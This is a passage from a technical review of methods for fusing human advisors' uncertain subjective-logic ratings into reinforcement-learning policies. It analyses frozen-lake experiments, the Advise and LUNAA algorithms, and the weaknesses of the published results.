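0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4

0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

The correct range is therefore 0.2 to 0.4. The published range would be right for a base rate of 0.5. The illustration also swaps the two cases, giving the belief of 0.2 to the tile that the advisor considers bad. The 2026 manuscript omits the illustration.

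Both versions of the range are 0.2 wide, but only the correct one extends both below and above 0.25, the probability with which an untrained agent picks each action. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 would make even the worst rating look like a recommendation. This error does not affect the calculated policies, because the program fuses the opinions before it projects them. After fusion and normalisation, the lowest rating at u = 0.8 reduces a probability of 0.25 to about 0.22, and the highest raises it to about 0.28.

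### From tiles to software models

Dagenais and David apply the method to *model-driven engineering*, where a *model transformation* is a rule that finds a pattern in a model and changes the part that matches. Repairing a faulty model may take a long sequence of these rules, and a rule that removes one fault can cause another. Engineers often cannot work out a good sequence by hand.

Dagenais and David treat the search for such a sequence as a reinforcement learning problem:

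| | On the lake | In engineering |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | the vehicle's tile | a pattern in the model |
| **Action** | a move | a transformation rule |
| **Reward** | 1 at the goal | for example, a higher score for fewer faults |
| **Policy** | which way to drive from each tile | which rule to apply to each pattern |

On the lake, for example, the rule for moving right places the vehicle on the tile in the next column of the same row.

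Their software finds all the rules whose patterns match the current model, uses the policy to choose one, applies it and records the reward. It repeats this until the model reaches a state that ends the episode, then updates the policy and restores the original model. According to the papers, the chosen rule is the one with the highest probability. If the software chooses this way during training, a small change in the probabilities has a very large effect. On [3, 2], for example, the vehicle would always drive right, because 0.348 is larger than 0.217. An agent that samples from its policy would drive right about a third of the time and continue to explore the alternatives.

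The papers suggest three uses. *Model synchronisation* restores consistency between two models of the same product, such as a mechanical design and an electrical one. The reward grows as the distance between them shrinks. Advice may be especially useful here because specialists from different fields are often unsure how to make the models consistent. In *model repair*, an engineer has to define what counts as an improvement, and advice can stop the program from trying to fix the model by making it ever larger. In *design-space exploration*, the program searches for good designs, and engineers can direct it towards decisions that have worked before.

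All three are much larger problems than the lake. The policy for the 12×12 map has 576 entries, and one rating directly changes at most four of them. Suppose a machine model has 20 features that can each be on or off, and each rule switches one feature. The model would have more than a million versions, and the policy would have about 21 million entries. Rating one complete version would directly change only 20 of those entries.

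Advice about patterns could apply much more widely. If an engineer gives a low rating to "a component with no connections", the program can apply it to every model that contains such a component. But the rules that lead to the pattern are then harder to find. For example, deleting a cable leaves a component unconnected only if the component has no other cable. The program therefore has to examine the rest of the model, and neither paper explains how it would do so.

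David and Dagenais describe two ways to use a policy after training. Engineers can keep it connected to their modelling software, where it keeps learning and can take new advice as requirements change. Or they can extract the most probable sequence of rules as a fixed script. A script is easier to inspect, certify and share, but it won't change if an advisor later learns that one of her ratings was wrong.

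## How much of the advisor's uncertainty reaches the policy

The advisor's rating of a tile sets the direction of the advice, and the advisor's distance from the tile sets its uncertainty. David and Dagenais require a notation that keeps the two separate, as an opinion does. The policy, however, holds only one number per action. Together, the fusion formulas amount to a single multiplication, which shows how much of the opinion remains after the merger.

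### One factor on the odds

The *odds* of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.25 has odds of 1/3. Let the advice be (b, d, u). The program writes the policy entry with no uncertainty, as (p, 1 − p, 0), and the formulas that David and Dagenais publish then become

Harmony = pu + pb = p(b + u)

Conflict = b(1 − p) + pd

Since b + d + u = 1, the divisor is

1 − Conflict = p(b + u) + (1 − p)(d + u)

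The fused probability p′ is the first term of this sum divided by the whole sum, and 1 − p′ is the second term divided by the whole sum. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the sum and leaves

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × (b + u)/(d + u)

Fusion therefore multiplies the odds of the action by (b + u)/(d + u). For the hole, the advice (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives a factor of 1/2. The odds fall from 1/3 to 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7 (0.143), as in the published example. For the goal, the advice (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives a factor of 2, and the probability rises to 0.40.

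Normalisation then weakens the effect but uses nothing else from the opinion, so two pieces of advice with the same factor always produce the same policy.

The rule is a special case of a general result in Dempster–Shafer theory, where b + u is the plausibility of "yes" and d + u the plausibility of "no". Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, explains that Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' plausibilities for each answer and then rescales them. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) credits Voorbraak with a proof that plausibilities, rescaled to sum to 1, can fully replace a belief function when Dempster's rule combines it with a probability. For an opinion, the rescaled plausibility of "yes" is

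q = (b + u)/(1 + u)

An advisor who gave only the probability q would produce the same policy as one who gave the whole opinion. The advice about the goal is equivalent to q = 2/3, and the advice about the hole to q = 1/3.

### Different opinions with the same effect

The table shows four opinions, the observations that could produce them under Jøsang's counting formula, and their effect before normalisation.

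| Opinion (b, d, u) | Observations | Factor | 0.25 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)** | 6 for, 2 against | 2 | 0.40 |
| **(0.5, 0, 0.5)** | 2 for, none against | 2 | 0.40 |
| **(0.5, 0.5, 0)** | unlimited, evenly divided | 1 | 0.25 |
| **(0, 0, 1)** | none | 1 | 0.25 |

The two opinions that double the odds, a rating of +1 at u = 0.2 and a rating of +2 at u = 0.5, are both examples in Dagenais and David's preprint. After fusion, the policy doesn't show whether the advice was mild praise from a well-informed advisor or high praise from a less informed one.

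The last two rows are the more awkward pair because "surely fifty-fifty" and "I do not know" both leave the policy unchanged. Dagenais and David objected to ordinary probability because it makes an advisor who knows nothing enter 0.5. Yet a vacuous opinion has q = 1/2, so their program treats ignorance exactly like a firm probability of 0.5.

In Denœux's terms, an opinion with some uncertainty contains a *weight of evidence* of ln((b + u)/u) in favour of the statement and ln((d + u)/u) against it. These weights are 1.39 and 0.69 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and 0.69 and 0 for (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their difference, which is the logarithm of the factor, is 0.69 for both opinions, but their totals are 2.08 and 0.69. Only the difference reaches the policy, so the total, which corresponds to what Keynes called weight, is lost.

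Denœux finds the same loss in logistic regression, a standard statistical method for classification. An output of 0.5 may mean that no feature of the case was informative, or that strong evidence pointed both ways. A program that keeps the underlying masses can distinguish the two, and can decline to pick a single class when the evidence is inconclusive.

Uncertainty still affects the policy. The factor is 1/u for a rating of +2, the highest, and u for −2. Before normalisation, a +2 rating raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.625 when u = 0.2, but only to 0.29 when u = 0.8. So u controls how strongly a favourable or unfavourable rating changes the policy, but nobody can recover u from the policy afterwards.

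### Which way the advice pushes

The factor is above 1 exactly when b is greater than d, and it does not include the base rate. This contradicts the 2024 preprint's claim that advice makes an action more likely when its belief exceeds the base rate and less likely when its belief is below it.

The preprint's examples include exceptions to its rule. A rating of 0 at u = 0.2 becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which changes nothing even though its belief is well above the base rate of 0.25. A rating of +1 at u = 0.833 has a belief of only 0.125, but it raises the probability from 0.25 to about 0.27. Under the rule, even a rating of +2 would count as negative advice at that distance, because its belief of 0.167 is below the base rate.

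Since the base rate drops out, the neutral point is one half, however many actions the agent has. Suppose an advisor is certain that a move has a 40% chance of being beneficial, written (0.4, 0.6, 0). Her estimate is higher than the untrained agent's entry for the move, which is 0.25, but the factor is 2/3, so fusion lowers the entry to 0.18.

This makes more sense for Jøsang's purpose. *Multi-Agent Preference Combination using Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2011) uses the operator to merge preferences and warns against confusing this with the fusion of evidence. A friend who is 40% for a film and 60% against it is, on balance, opposed to it, but an advisor who estimates a 40% chance is not opposing someone who estimated 25%.

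### Certain advice and repeated advice

A rating of −2 with no uncertainty has a factor of zero, so the probability of the action becomes zero. Further advice cannot raise it, because any finite factor times zero is zero, and equally certain advice in favor of the action makes the formula undefined. The agent cannot raise it through experience either, because it never takes the action and so never gets a return from it. If an advisor mistook [1, 2] and [2, 1] for holes and was certain of both, the vehicle could never reach the goal.

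Praise given with certainty has a much weaker effect. A rating of +2 at u = 0 raises the entry to 1, but the other three entries in the row are still 0.25, so normalisation lowers the action's probability to 0.57. An engineer could avoid the permanent ban by keeping u at or above, say, 0.01. The lowest rating would then reduce 0.25 to about 0.003, which a later success could reverse.

When several advisors rate the same tile, their factors multiply. Ten advisors who each rate the hole −2 at u = 0.5 multiply the vehicle's odds of driving into it by 1/1,024, which lowers the probability to about 0.03%. That may be reasonable if all ten have looked at the tile, but if they all heard about it from one scout, the program has counted one observation ten times.

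The problem comes from Dempster's rule, which constraint fusion extends. Pichon (2025) points out in *Combination of belief functions* that the rule is meant for independent and reliable evidence, and that not all evidence is. Denœux (2007) proposed a "cautious rule" in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. This rule is idempotent, meaning that combining an opinion with itself changes nothing.

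Subjective logic already has a remedy, averaging fusion. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) recommends it even for observers who have interpreted the same evidence differently. A program could average the ten opinions and then fuse the result with the policy once. The factor would stay at 1/2, but somebody would have to specify that the advisors shared a source.

### The same arithmetic in Advise

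Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), arrived at a very similar calculation without subjective logic. In their algorithm, Advise, a person watches the agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". The algorithm has one parameter, the *consistency* C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors come from noise between the person and the agent. In a footnote, they distinguish C from anyone's confidence in the feedback.

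Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Judged by its own labels alone, the action is optimal with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This corresponds to odds of (C/(1 − C))^Δ, so each "right" label contributes a factor of C/(1 − C). A single label has the same factor as an opinion if

C = (b + u)/(1 + u)

which is q again. The opinion about the goal acts like one "right" label with a consistency of 2/3. For the hole the formula gives C = 1/3, and a "right" label that is correct a third of the time is equivalent to a "wrong" label that is correct two thirds of the time.

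To choose an action, Advise also assumes that only one action in each state is optimal, so a label in favour of one counts against the rest. Each action a gets the weight

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

and the algorithm multiplies these weights by the agent's own policy. On [3, 2], one "right" label for driving right, with C = 2/3, gives that move a weight of 2/3 and each of the others 1/3. The untrained agent's probabilities become 0.40 and three times 0.20, the same as after fusion with a single opinion about all four actions, so the advice keeps its full effect.

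Advise discards the amount of evidence in the same way. Ten "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give Δ = 0, the same as no labels. Griffith and colleagues also observe that setting C near 0.5 is equivalent to using no feedback. Advise normally uses one C for all labels, but a version that calculated a separate C for each label from the rating and the advisor's distance would reproduce every factor that an opinion can produce.

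### When one factor is enough

None of this is necessarily a fault if the advisor speaks only once. To update on advice about a yes-or-no statement, a Bayesian listener needs to know only how much more likely the advisor would be to give it if the statement were true than if it were false. The listener multiplies the odds that the statement is true by this ratio. The agent has to end up with one probability per action, and its learning rule ignores how that probability arose, so the agent would have no use for a separate record of the advisor's uncertainty.

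This is a good defence of the published procedure, in which all the advice arrives before the first move. But it would also justify a form on which the advisor enters a single probability, because q would have the same effect. On this view, subjective logic contributes a convenient way to calculate the factor from a rating and a distance. This usefully spares the advisor from working out q herself, but the uncertainty is not kept separate after that.

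The defence no longer holds when advice arrives during training, which David and Dagenais say their approach could accommodate. The program gives every policy entry u = 0, whether the entry comes from no experience or from 10,000 episodes. A rating of +2 at u = 0.5 therefore doubles the odds in both cases, although a sensible listener would change her mind less after 10,000 episodes.

### Policies that record their own uncertainty

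To keep the two parts of an opinion separate, the policy needs some uncertainty of its own. Suppose the program stores the untrained agent's entry as (0.05, 0.15, 0.8, 0.25). Its projected probability is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.25, as before. For the "surely fifty-fifty" advice, constraint fusion now gives

Harmony = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.425

Conflict = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10

b = 0.425/0.90 ≈ 0.47

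The fused opinion has no uncertainty, so the probability is also 0.47. A vacuous opinion still leaves the entry at 0.25. The two opinions that used to double the odds now have different results as well:

| Advice (b, d, u) | Result if the entry has u = 0 | Result if the entry has u = 0.8 | Uncertainty left in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0.5, 0.5, 0)** | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0 |
| **(0, 0, 1)** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
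| **(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)** | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| **(0.5, 0, 0.5)** | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

All the figures assume a base rate of 0.25 and come before normalisation.

The change would also draw the vehicle towards tiles that the advisor considers neither good nor bad. A rating of 0 at u = 0.5 is the opinion (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which now raises the entry from 0.25 to about 0.36. To prevent this, the program would have to divide a neutral rating's weight between belief and disbelief in a ratio of roughly one to three, to match the base rate.

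An engineer also has to decide where the entry's uncertainty comes from. In *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Zennaro and Jøsang (2020) calculate it from the agent's experience. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a simplified learning problem, the agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions, each with an unknown distribution of rewards. Their agent holds one opinion about which action is best, with a belief for each action and a shared uncertainty, u. It starts with u = 1 and equal base rates. When an action earns a reward above a comparison value, the program adds evidence for that action and recalculates the opinion with Jøsang's counting formula, using one count for each action. In the best-performing version, the comparison value is the highest average reward among the other actions. With four actions, the first unit of evidence reduces u to 2/3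 and raises the favoured action's probability from 0.25 to 0.50.

The same counts could determine how much weight the agent gives an advisor. Suppose one agent has no experience, while another has 18 units of evidence spread evenly over the four actions. Both give "right" a probability of 0.25. Advice of (0.5, 0, 0.5) is worth two observations in favour. If the program adds these to the counts, the inexperienced agent's probability rises to 0.625 and the experienced agent's to 0.32. Under the published method, both would rise to 0.40 before normalisation.

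However, counts are not always a good guide to knowledge. Zennaro and Jøsang tried their agent on four problems, and on three of them it chose the best action only slightly more often than chance. In one of those three, the rewards varied widely, and u fell quickly because lucky high rewards counted as evidence. On the frozen lake, u would instead stay at 1 through any number of falls, because every reward is zero until the vehicle reaches the goal.

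Griffith and colleagues keep the agent's uncertainty outside the policy by storing a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. To obtain a policy, the learner repeatedly draws a value for every action and sets each action's probability to how often its value is highest. This policy is then multiplied by the one derived from the person's labels. With little experience, the agent's probabilities are nearly equal, so the labels largely determine the product. As the agent gains experience, its own policy becomes more definite and the same labels matter less. The multiplication uses only single probabilities, but the distributions remain available for the next decision.

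### Deciding when to ask again

An agent that tracks its uncertainty can also use it to decide when to ask for help. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), in which the agent asks for advice in states where its epistemic uncertainty is high. The method assumes that advice is limited and may be imperfect. It estimates uncertainty by making small changes to standard learners that use value functions. In a grid world and Pong, RCMP did better than asking at random, not asking at all, and Importance Advising, an earlier method for choosing when to give advice.

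Dagenais and David's agent, as it stands, could not use a rule that asks for more advice when uncertainty is high. The program calculates a fused entry's uncertainty by multiplying the advisor's uncertainty by the policy's and dividing by 1 − Conflict. The policy's uncertainty is always zero, so the result is zero too. With the uncertain entry in the table above, a program could ask for more advice whenever u exceeds 0.3. It would ask again after the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5), which leaves an uncertainty of 0.43, but not after (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which leaves 0.18.

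The program would also need to record whom it had asked, because an answer of "I do not know" leaves the agent's uncertainty unchanged, and the rule would send the same advisor the same question again. If an advisor has never seen the far corner of the lake, the program should ask someone else or send the vehicle to look. If an advisor had entered u = 1 because she could not rank two routes, the program would keep looking for evidence that cannot settle how to rank them.

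## Experiments with uncertain and mistaken advice

David and Dagenais tested their method on the 12×12 lake, where an unadvised agent averages 698 successes in 10,000 episodes. Uncertain advice raised that average in all but one condition. But the advisors always rated the holes and the goal correctly, so the results mostly show how much an agent gains from good advice to which it gives only partial weight. Other researchers have tested advice that is sometimes or always wrong, where an advisor's uncertainty matters more.

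### The frozen-lake study

The study had three kinds of advisor, all of whom gave their advice before the agent's first move.

The first was an *oracle*, a program with access to the whole map. It rated either every tile or only the holes and the goal, which make up about a fifth of the tiles. According to Dagenais and David's 2024 preprint, the oracle rated the goal +2 and each hole −2. It rated an ice tile +1 if it had no neighboring holes, 0 if it had one, and −1 if it had more than one.

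The second advisor was one of the two researchers, who also knew the whole map and rated 10% or 5% of the tiles (about 14 or 7 ratings). For both the oracle and this advisor, the researchers gave every rating the same uncertainty u and repeated the experiment at five levels of u.

In the third arrangement, both researchers gave advice from different corners of the map, and a program calculated u from their distance to each tile.

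The table shows the average number of successes over 30 runs for the first two advisors in the 2026 manuscript.

| u | Oracle, all tiles | Oracle, holes and goal | One person, 10% of tiles | One person, 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| **0.2** | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| **0.4** | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| **0.6** | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
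| **0.8** | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The oracle's scores are near-perfect at u = 0 because warnings given with certainty act as permanent bans. An agent with such a warning for every hole can never fall in, so it only has to find the goal before its moves run out.

From u = 0.4 upwards, the person who rated 10% of the tiles did better on average than the oracle that rated twice as many. One possible reason is that the oracle warned about every hole, including those far from any sensible route, while a person can choose to rate tiles along such a route.

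In 2024, Dagenais and David reported that the person with 14 ratings beat the oracle that rated every tile at u = 0.2 and u = 0.8, which they attributed to human creativity. In 2026, however, the full oracle was ahead at every level of u.

David and Dagenais also recommend that uncertain advisors give less advice. At u = 0.6 and above, they found no statistically significant difference between rating 10% of the tiles and rating 5%. This supports the recommendation only weakly, because 30 runs may not be enough to detect a real difference. The oracle's results are evidence against it. At u = 0.6, the agent scored 5,094 when the oracle rated every tile and 2,178 when it rated only the holes and the goal, so the extra advice seems to have helped even though the agent heavily discounted it.

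### The condition that fell below no advice

At an uncertainty of u = 0.8, agents advised by the oracle that rated only the holes and the goal scored 524, compared with 698 for agents without advice. The advised agents collected rewards earlier, but after about 4,500 episodes they stopped improving for a while, and the unadvised agents overtook them. David and Dagenais conclude that a modest amount of very uncertain advice may help early in learning and hinder later.

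The advice should help a little rather than hinder. Each warning lowered the chance of driving into a hole from 0.25 to about 0.22, and the rating for the goal made the last move slightly more likely.

Chance is a more likely explanation. The difference between 698 and 524 is about 5,200 successes over 30 runs. A single run can produce up to 10,000 successes, so one lucky run among the unadvised agents could account for the whole gap. The manuscript does not cite a significance test for this comparison.

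The 2024 run gave the opposite result. In that run the same condition scored 878, and the unadvised agent scored 607. One lucky run could explain this gap as well, since it comes to about 8,100 successes. Other conditions also changed a great deal between the two versions:

| Condition | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 607 | 698 |
| **Oracle, all tiles, u = 0.6** | 2,752 | 5,094 |
| **Oracle, holes and goal, u = 0.8** | 878 | 524 |
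| **One person, 10% of tiles, u = 0.8** | 1,908 | 1,126 |
| **One person, 5% of tiles, u = 0.8** | 629 | 1,109 |

Changes to the software between the versions may explain some of these differences. Still, the differences suggest that gaps of a few hundred successes at high uncertainty mean little. The 2024 preprint is also inconsistent about its lowest result, 629. Dagenais and David write in one place that every advised agent did better than the unadvised one, and in another that the agent with this result did not.

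The broad pattern is much better supported. In both versions, every advisor's average was more than twice the unadvised average at u = 0.4 and more than seven times the unadvised average at u = 0.2.

### Two advisors in different corners

When both researchers gave advice, they used two arrangements, which they call sequential and parallel. In the sequential one, the first advisor stands at the start and the second at the goal. In the parallel one, they stand in the other two corners. The 2026 averages were:

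| | Each rates 10% of tiles | Each rates 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequential** | 8,078 | 5,037 |
| **Parallel** | 5,429 | 4,131 |

David and Dagenais interpret this as a reason to let one advisor guide the agent through the first part of a problem and then hand over to another. But the experiment included no handover. Both advisors gave all their ratings before the agent moved, and the arrangements differ only in where the advisors stand.

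The advisors' positions are enough to explain the result. The longest distance on this map is 22 moves, and every tile on the diagonal from start to goal is 11 moves from each of the other two corners, so a parallel advisor's uncertainty is 0.5 for all of those tiles. An advisor at the start has an uncertainty of only 0.27 about tile [3, 3], and one at the goal has none about the goal. A rating of +2 from the advisor at the goal would raise the probability of the final move from 0.25 to 0.57, while the same rating from one parallel advisor would raise it to 0.35. In the 2024 preprint, Dagenais and David give a similar explanation, that sequential advisors are less uncertain about the areas that matter most.

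The parallel arrangement's one advantage in 2024 was that its agents explored more of the map. When each agent had advice about 10% of the tiles, they visited as many tiles as agents whose advice was certain and covered the whole map.

### What correct advice can show

In the experiments with the oracle and with one person, the advisor knew the map perfectly, and the researchers chose the value of u. The ratings stayed correct as u rose, but the program discounted them more, so the average was bound to fall.

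The size of the discount follows from the comparison with Advise. Fusion treats a rating of +2 or −2 like a label that is correct with probability

r = 1/(1 + u)

At u = 0.2 the program treats these ratings as 83% reliable, and at u = 0.8 as 56% reliable, barely better than a coin toss. The oracle's ratings of the holes and the goal were always correct, so the study measures how much discounting reliable advice hurts learning. The best value of u in such a study is zero.

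The oracle's other ratings are more debatable, because they favor tiles with fewer holes beside them rather than tiles closer to the goal. On the 4×4 lake, its rules would give −1 to [1, 2], which has two holes beside it but is one of the two tiles that every route must use. The rule probably did little harm on the 12×12 map printed in the 2024 preprint, where one of the shortest routes (22 moves) avoids every tile rated −1.

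The study also compares advised agents only with unadvised agents and agents that move at random. It does not include agents that use reward shaping or Advise, or agents that receive a plain probability from the advisor. The condition with u = 0 is the closest to a plain probability, and it had the highest average for every advisor in both versions.

The number of runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The appendix to the 2024 preprint contains one list of ratings for each advisor and quota. Repeating an experiment 30 times with the same list shows how much luck affects the learner, but not how much advisors differ. The main experiments also used a single map, although Dagenais and David tried others informally and saw the same trends.

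Both versions discuss some limits, but neither includes wrong advice among them. The researchers tested only one type of learning algorithm, and in 2024 they acknowledged that they might have learned to exploit the rating scale while practising. They also noted that advisors who can give only a few ratings tend to use them where they feel most certain.

### Feedback with random errors

Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, with a simulated person who labeled the agent's actions, varying how often the person gave labels and how often those labels were correct. The tests used small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5×5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and in Frogger it had to cross a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards.

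The experiments compared Advise with reward shaping and two other methods. *Action Biasing* adds a value for the feedback to the agent's own estimates when the agent chooses an action. *Control Sharing* sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. Each test covered 300 episodes and 500 runs. The table shows improvement over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the highest possible reward, so 0 means no improvement. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

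| Feedback | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every action, always correct** | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| **One action in ten, always correct** | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| **Half of all actions, 80% correct** | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.18, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| **Every action, 55% correct** | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −2.87, −0.32 | −0.47, 0.00 |

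The last row shows the benefit of knowing how reliable an advisor is. Labels that are 55% correct contain little information, and Advise gave them little weight, so it performed about as well as a learner without feedback. The other three methods did worse than that learner in Pac-Man.

The comparison favours Advise, however, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true error rate and tuned the other methods on perfect feedback. When they tried other settings for Action Biasing on the 55% feedback in Pac-Man, the best was zero, which ignores the person. An engineer who knew the error rate could have chosen that setting.

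Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens when Advise's estimate of the feedback's reliability is wrong. The labels were 80% correct and covered half of the agent's actions. With the estimate set to 55%, Advise lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. With the estimate set to 100%, it learned faster than with the correct figure. The researchers warn that overestimating can lead to a poor policy in other cases, especially when feedback is rare.

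Trusting the advice too much probably did so little damage because the errors were random. If a person labels the same action five times and each label has an 80% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 94% of the time. Repetition would not help with an advisor with a false map, because she would make the same mistake all five times.

### Wrong advice that comes with a warning

In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert tested random and repeated errors in advice, and whether signs of an advisor's uncertainty can protect the agent from them. Their agent crosses a grid of 20 tiles, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for entering a fire. For the first 20 episodes, a simulated advisor recommends an action on each tile, and the advice is correct on all but one.

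Their algorithm, LUNAA, calculates a separate level of trust for each piece of advice on each tile, from 0 to 1. It uses three indicators and takes the lowest:

- *Consistency* measures how often the advisor has recommended the same action there. If she did so in 8 of the last 10 cases, the indicator is 0.6, and at 5 or fewer it is 0.
- *Retrospective optimality* compares the best total reward the agent has ever collected after that advice with its best and worst results elsewhere.
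- *Behavioural cues* are signs of hesitation, such as a slow response.

Scherf and colleagues compared LUNAA with a simpler rule, under which the agent gradually relies more on its own policy, at the same rate on every tile. When the advisor's wrong advice varied from one occasion to the next, the first two indicators were enough for the agent to learn significantly faster than under the simpler rule, and faster than without advice.

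When she always recommended the same wrong action, the agent no longer learned faster with those two indicators than under the simpler rule, and both methods were significantly slower than learning without advice. Scherf and colleagues then added simulated cues, which showed hesitation for 95% of the wrong advice and only 5% of the correct advice. Because the agent could now tell when she was unsure, it learned faster from the same advice than in all the other conditions, including the one without advice.

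This is better evidence for the value of expressing uncertainty than the frozen-lake study, but the benefit depends on an accurate signal. Compared with learning without advice, the agent still learned faster when the advisor seemed hesitant about half of her correct advice, but more slowly when she seemed confident about half of her wrong advice. In the second case, the cues average about 0.5, so the agent may follow the wrong recommendation up to half the time. Overconfidence was therefore more harmful here than excessive doubt, unlike in Griffith and colleagues' test with random errors.

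Scherf and colleagues also tested whether real people show such signs by asking 28 participants to advise a robot sorting objects into boxes. In one task the objects and boxes were coloured, which suggested sorting by colour, but the robot earned its reward for sorting by weight. In another, participants knew that weight mattered and could see what was inside each object, but some of the objects were unfamiliar.

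| Task | Type of advice | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading colours, no feedback on results** | which box to use | 1.60 s |
| | other steps | 1.81 s |
| **Sorting by weight** | which box, unfamiliar object | 2.56 s |
| | which box, familiar object | 1.17 s |
| | other steps | 1.27 s |

People hesitated over unfamiliar objects, where they knew they lacked information. But when the colours misled them, they gave their mistaken advice slightly faster than their other advice. Once they were told after each attempt whether the robot had sorted correctly, they took longer to choose a box. Facial movements were a less useful sign and did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

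A form on which advisors enter u would have the same problem. An advisor who has never seen the far corner of the lake could report being uncertain about it, but one who believes a wrong map would have no doubts to report.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent can guard against confident mistakes by checking advice against results. The 2022 system by Guo and colleagues combines feedback from several trainers into one reward signal and keeps a trust estimate for each trainer. According to Dagenais and David, the system measures a trainer's trustworthiness by the projected probability of an opinion about her.

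With Jøsang's counting formula, such a record could temper an overconfident rating. Suppose the agent has checked ten of an advisor's ratings and eight were correct. The opinion "this advisor is reliable" is then (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and with a base rate of 0.5 its projected probability is 0.75. The advisor now rates a tile −2 with no uncertainty, which is the opinion (0, 1, 0). If the program scales her disbelief by 0.75 and counts the rest as uncertainty, the opinion becomes (0, 0.75, 0.25). Fusion then lowers a probability of 0.25 to about 0.08 rather than to zero, so the agent can still discover that she was wrong.

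An agent can also learn how much weight to give the advice in each state. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, used an existing method of this type to train a simulated humanoid to walk. They trained one agent with advice that matched the reward exactly and another with advice from a person who preferred the humanoid to stand upright, which conflicts with walking efficiently. The second agent still came close to the best possible performance.

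Verma and colleagues point out that a person who sees the humanoid walk well may assume that it followed her advice even if it didn't. They therefore had a program draw two diagrams, one of the person's preferences between postures and one of the preferences implied by what the agent had learned. In a study, all 20 participants saw that the diagrams differed, and 85% correctly concluded that the agent preferred a bent posture.

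An agent that judges advice by its results must act on some bad advice before it can learn to distrust it. On the frozen lake, it might wait a long time for a first success to check the advice against. If the advisor states how uncertain they are, however, the agent can use that information before its first move.

### An experiment that would isolate the value of stating uncertainty

To measure how useful such statements are, researchers would need advisors who are sometimes wrong and have some idea when. They could show each advisor a new map, with some tiles in plain view and others visible only for a moment. The advisor would rate 20 tiles and state her uncertainty about each. Suppose she is 95% accurate about the ten tiles she saw clearly and 60% accurate about the ten she glimpsed. On average, half a rating in the first group and four in the second will be wrong. A program that uses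 the same u for all 20 must give the second group too much weight or the first too little. With the formula above, the right values of u for ratings of −2 and +2 are about 0.05 for the first group and 0.67 for the second.

The ratings would stay the same in every condition with advice, and only the information about uncertainty would change:

| Condition | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| **Stated uncertainty** | each rating with the advisor's own u |
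| **Shuffled uncertainty** | the same ratings and the same values of u, paired at random |
| **Constant uncertainty** | the same ratings, all with one well-chosen u |
| **Plain probability** | one probability for each rating, calculated from the rating and u |
| **No advice** | nothing |

The most informative comparison is between stated and shuffled uncertainty. Both discount the advice by the same amount overall, so if stated uncertainty does better, the advisor must know something about which of her ratings to doubt. The constant condition shows whether an engineer could do as well by choosing one sensible discount for everyone. Researchers could also test reward shaping and Advise with the same ratings to see whether the method of delivering advice matters more than the uncertainty attached to it.

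The experiment should use many maps and advisors, and report what share of agents ever find a reliable route, since a few lucky runs can dominate an average. Detecting a rise in that share from 15% to 30%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, would take about 120 runs in each condition, four times as many as in the frozen-lake study. A language model could rate hundreds of partly hidden maps at low cost, but researchers would have to check separately whether its stated uncertainty predicts its errors, and human advisors might behave differently from the model.

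Under the published method, single probabilities should perform exactly as well as subjective logic opinions, which state uncertainty explicitly, because both produce the same policy. An experiment that gives subjective logic a chance to do better would need a policy that keeps its own uncertainty and some advice that arrives during training. If opinions still did no better than single probabilities, the benefit would come from asking advisors how sure they are, and a simpler representation would be enough.
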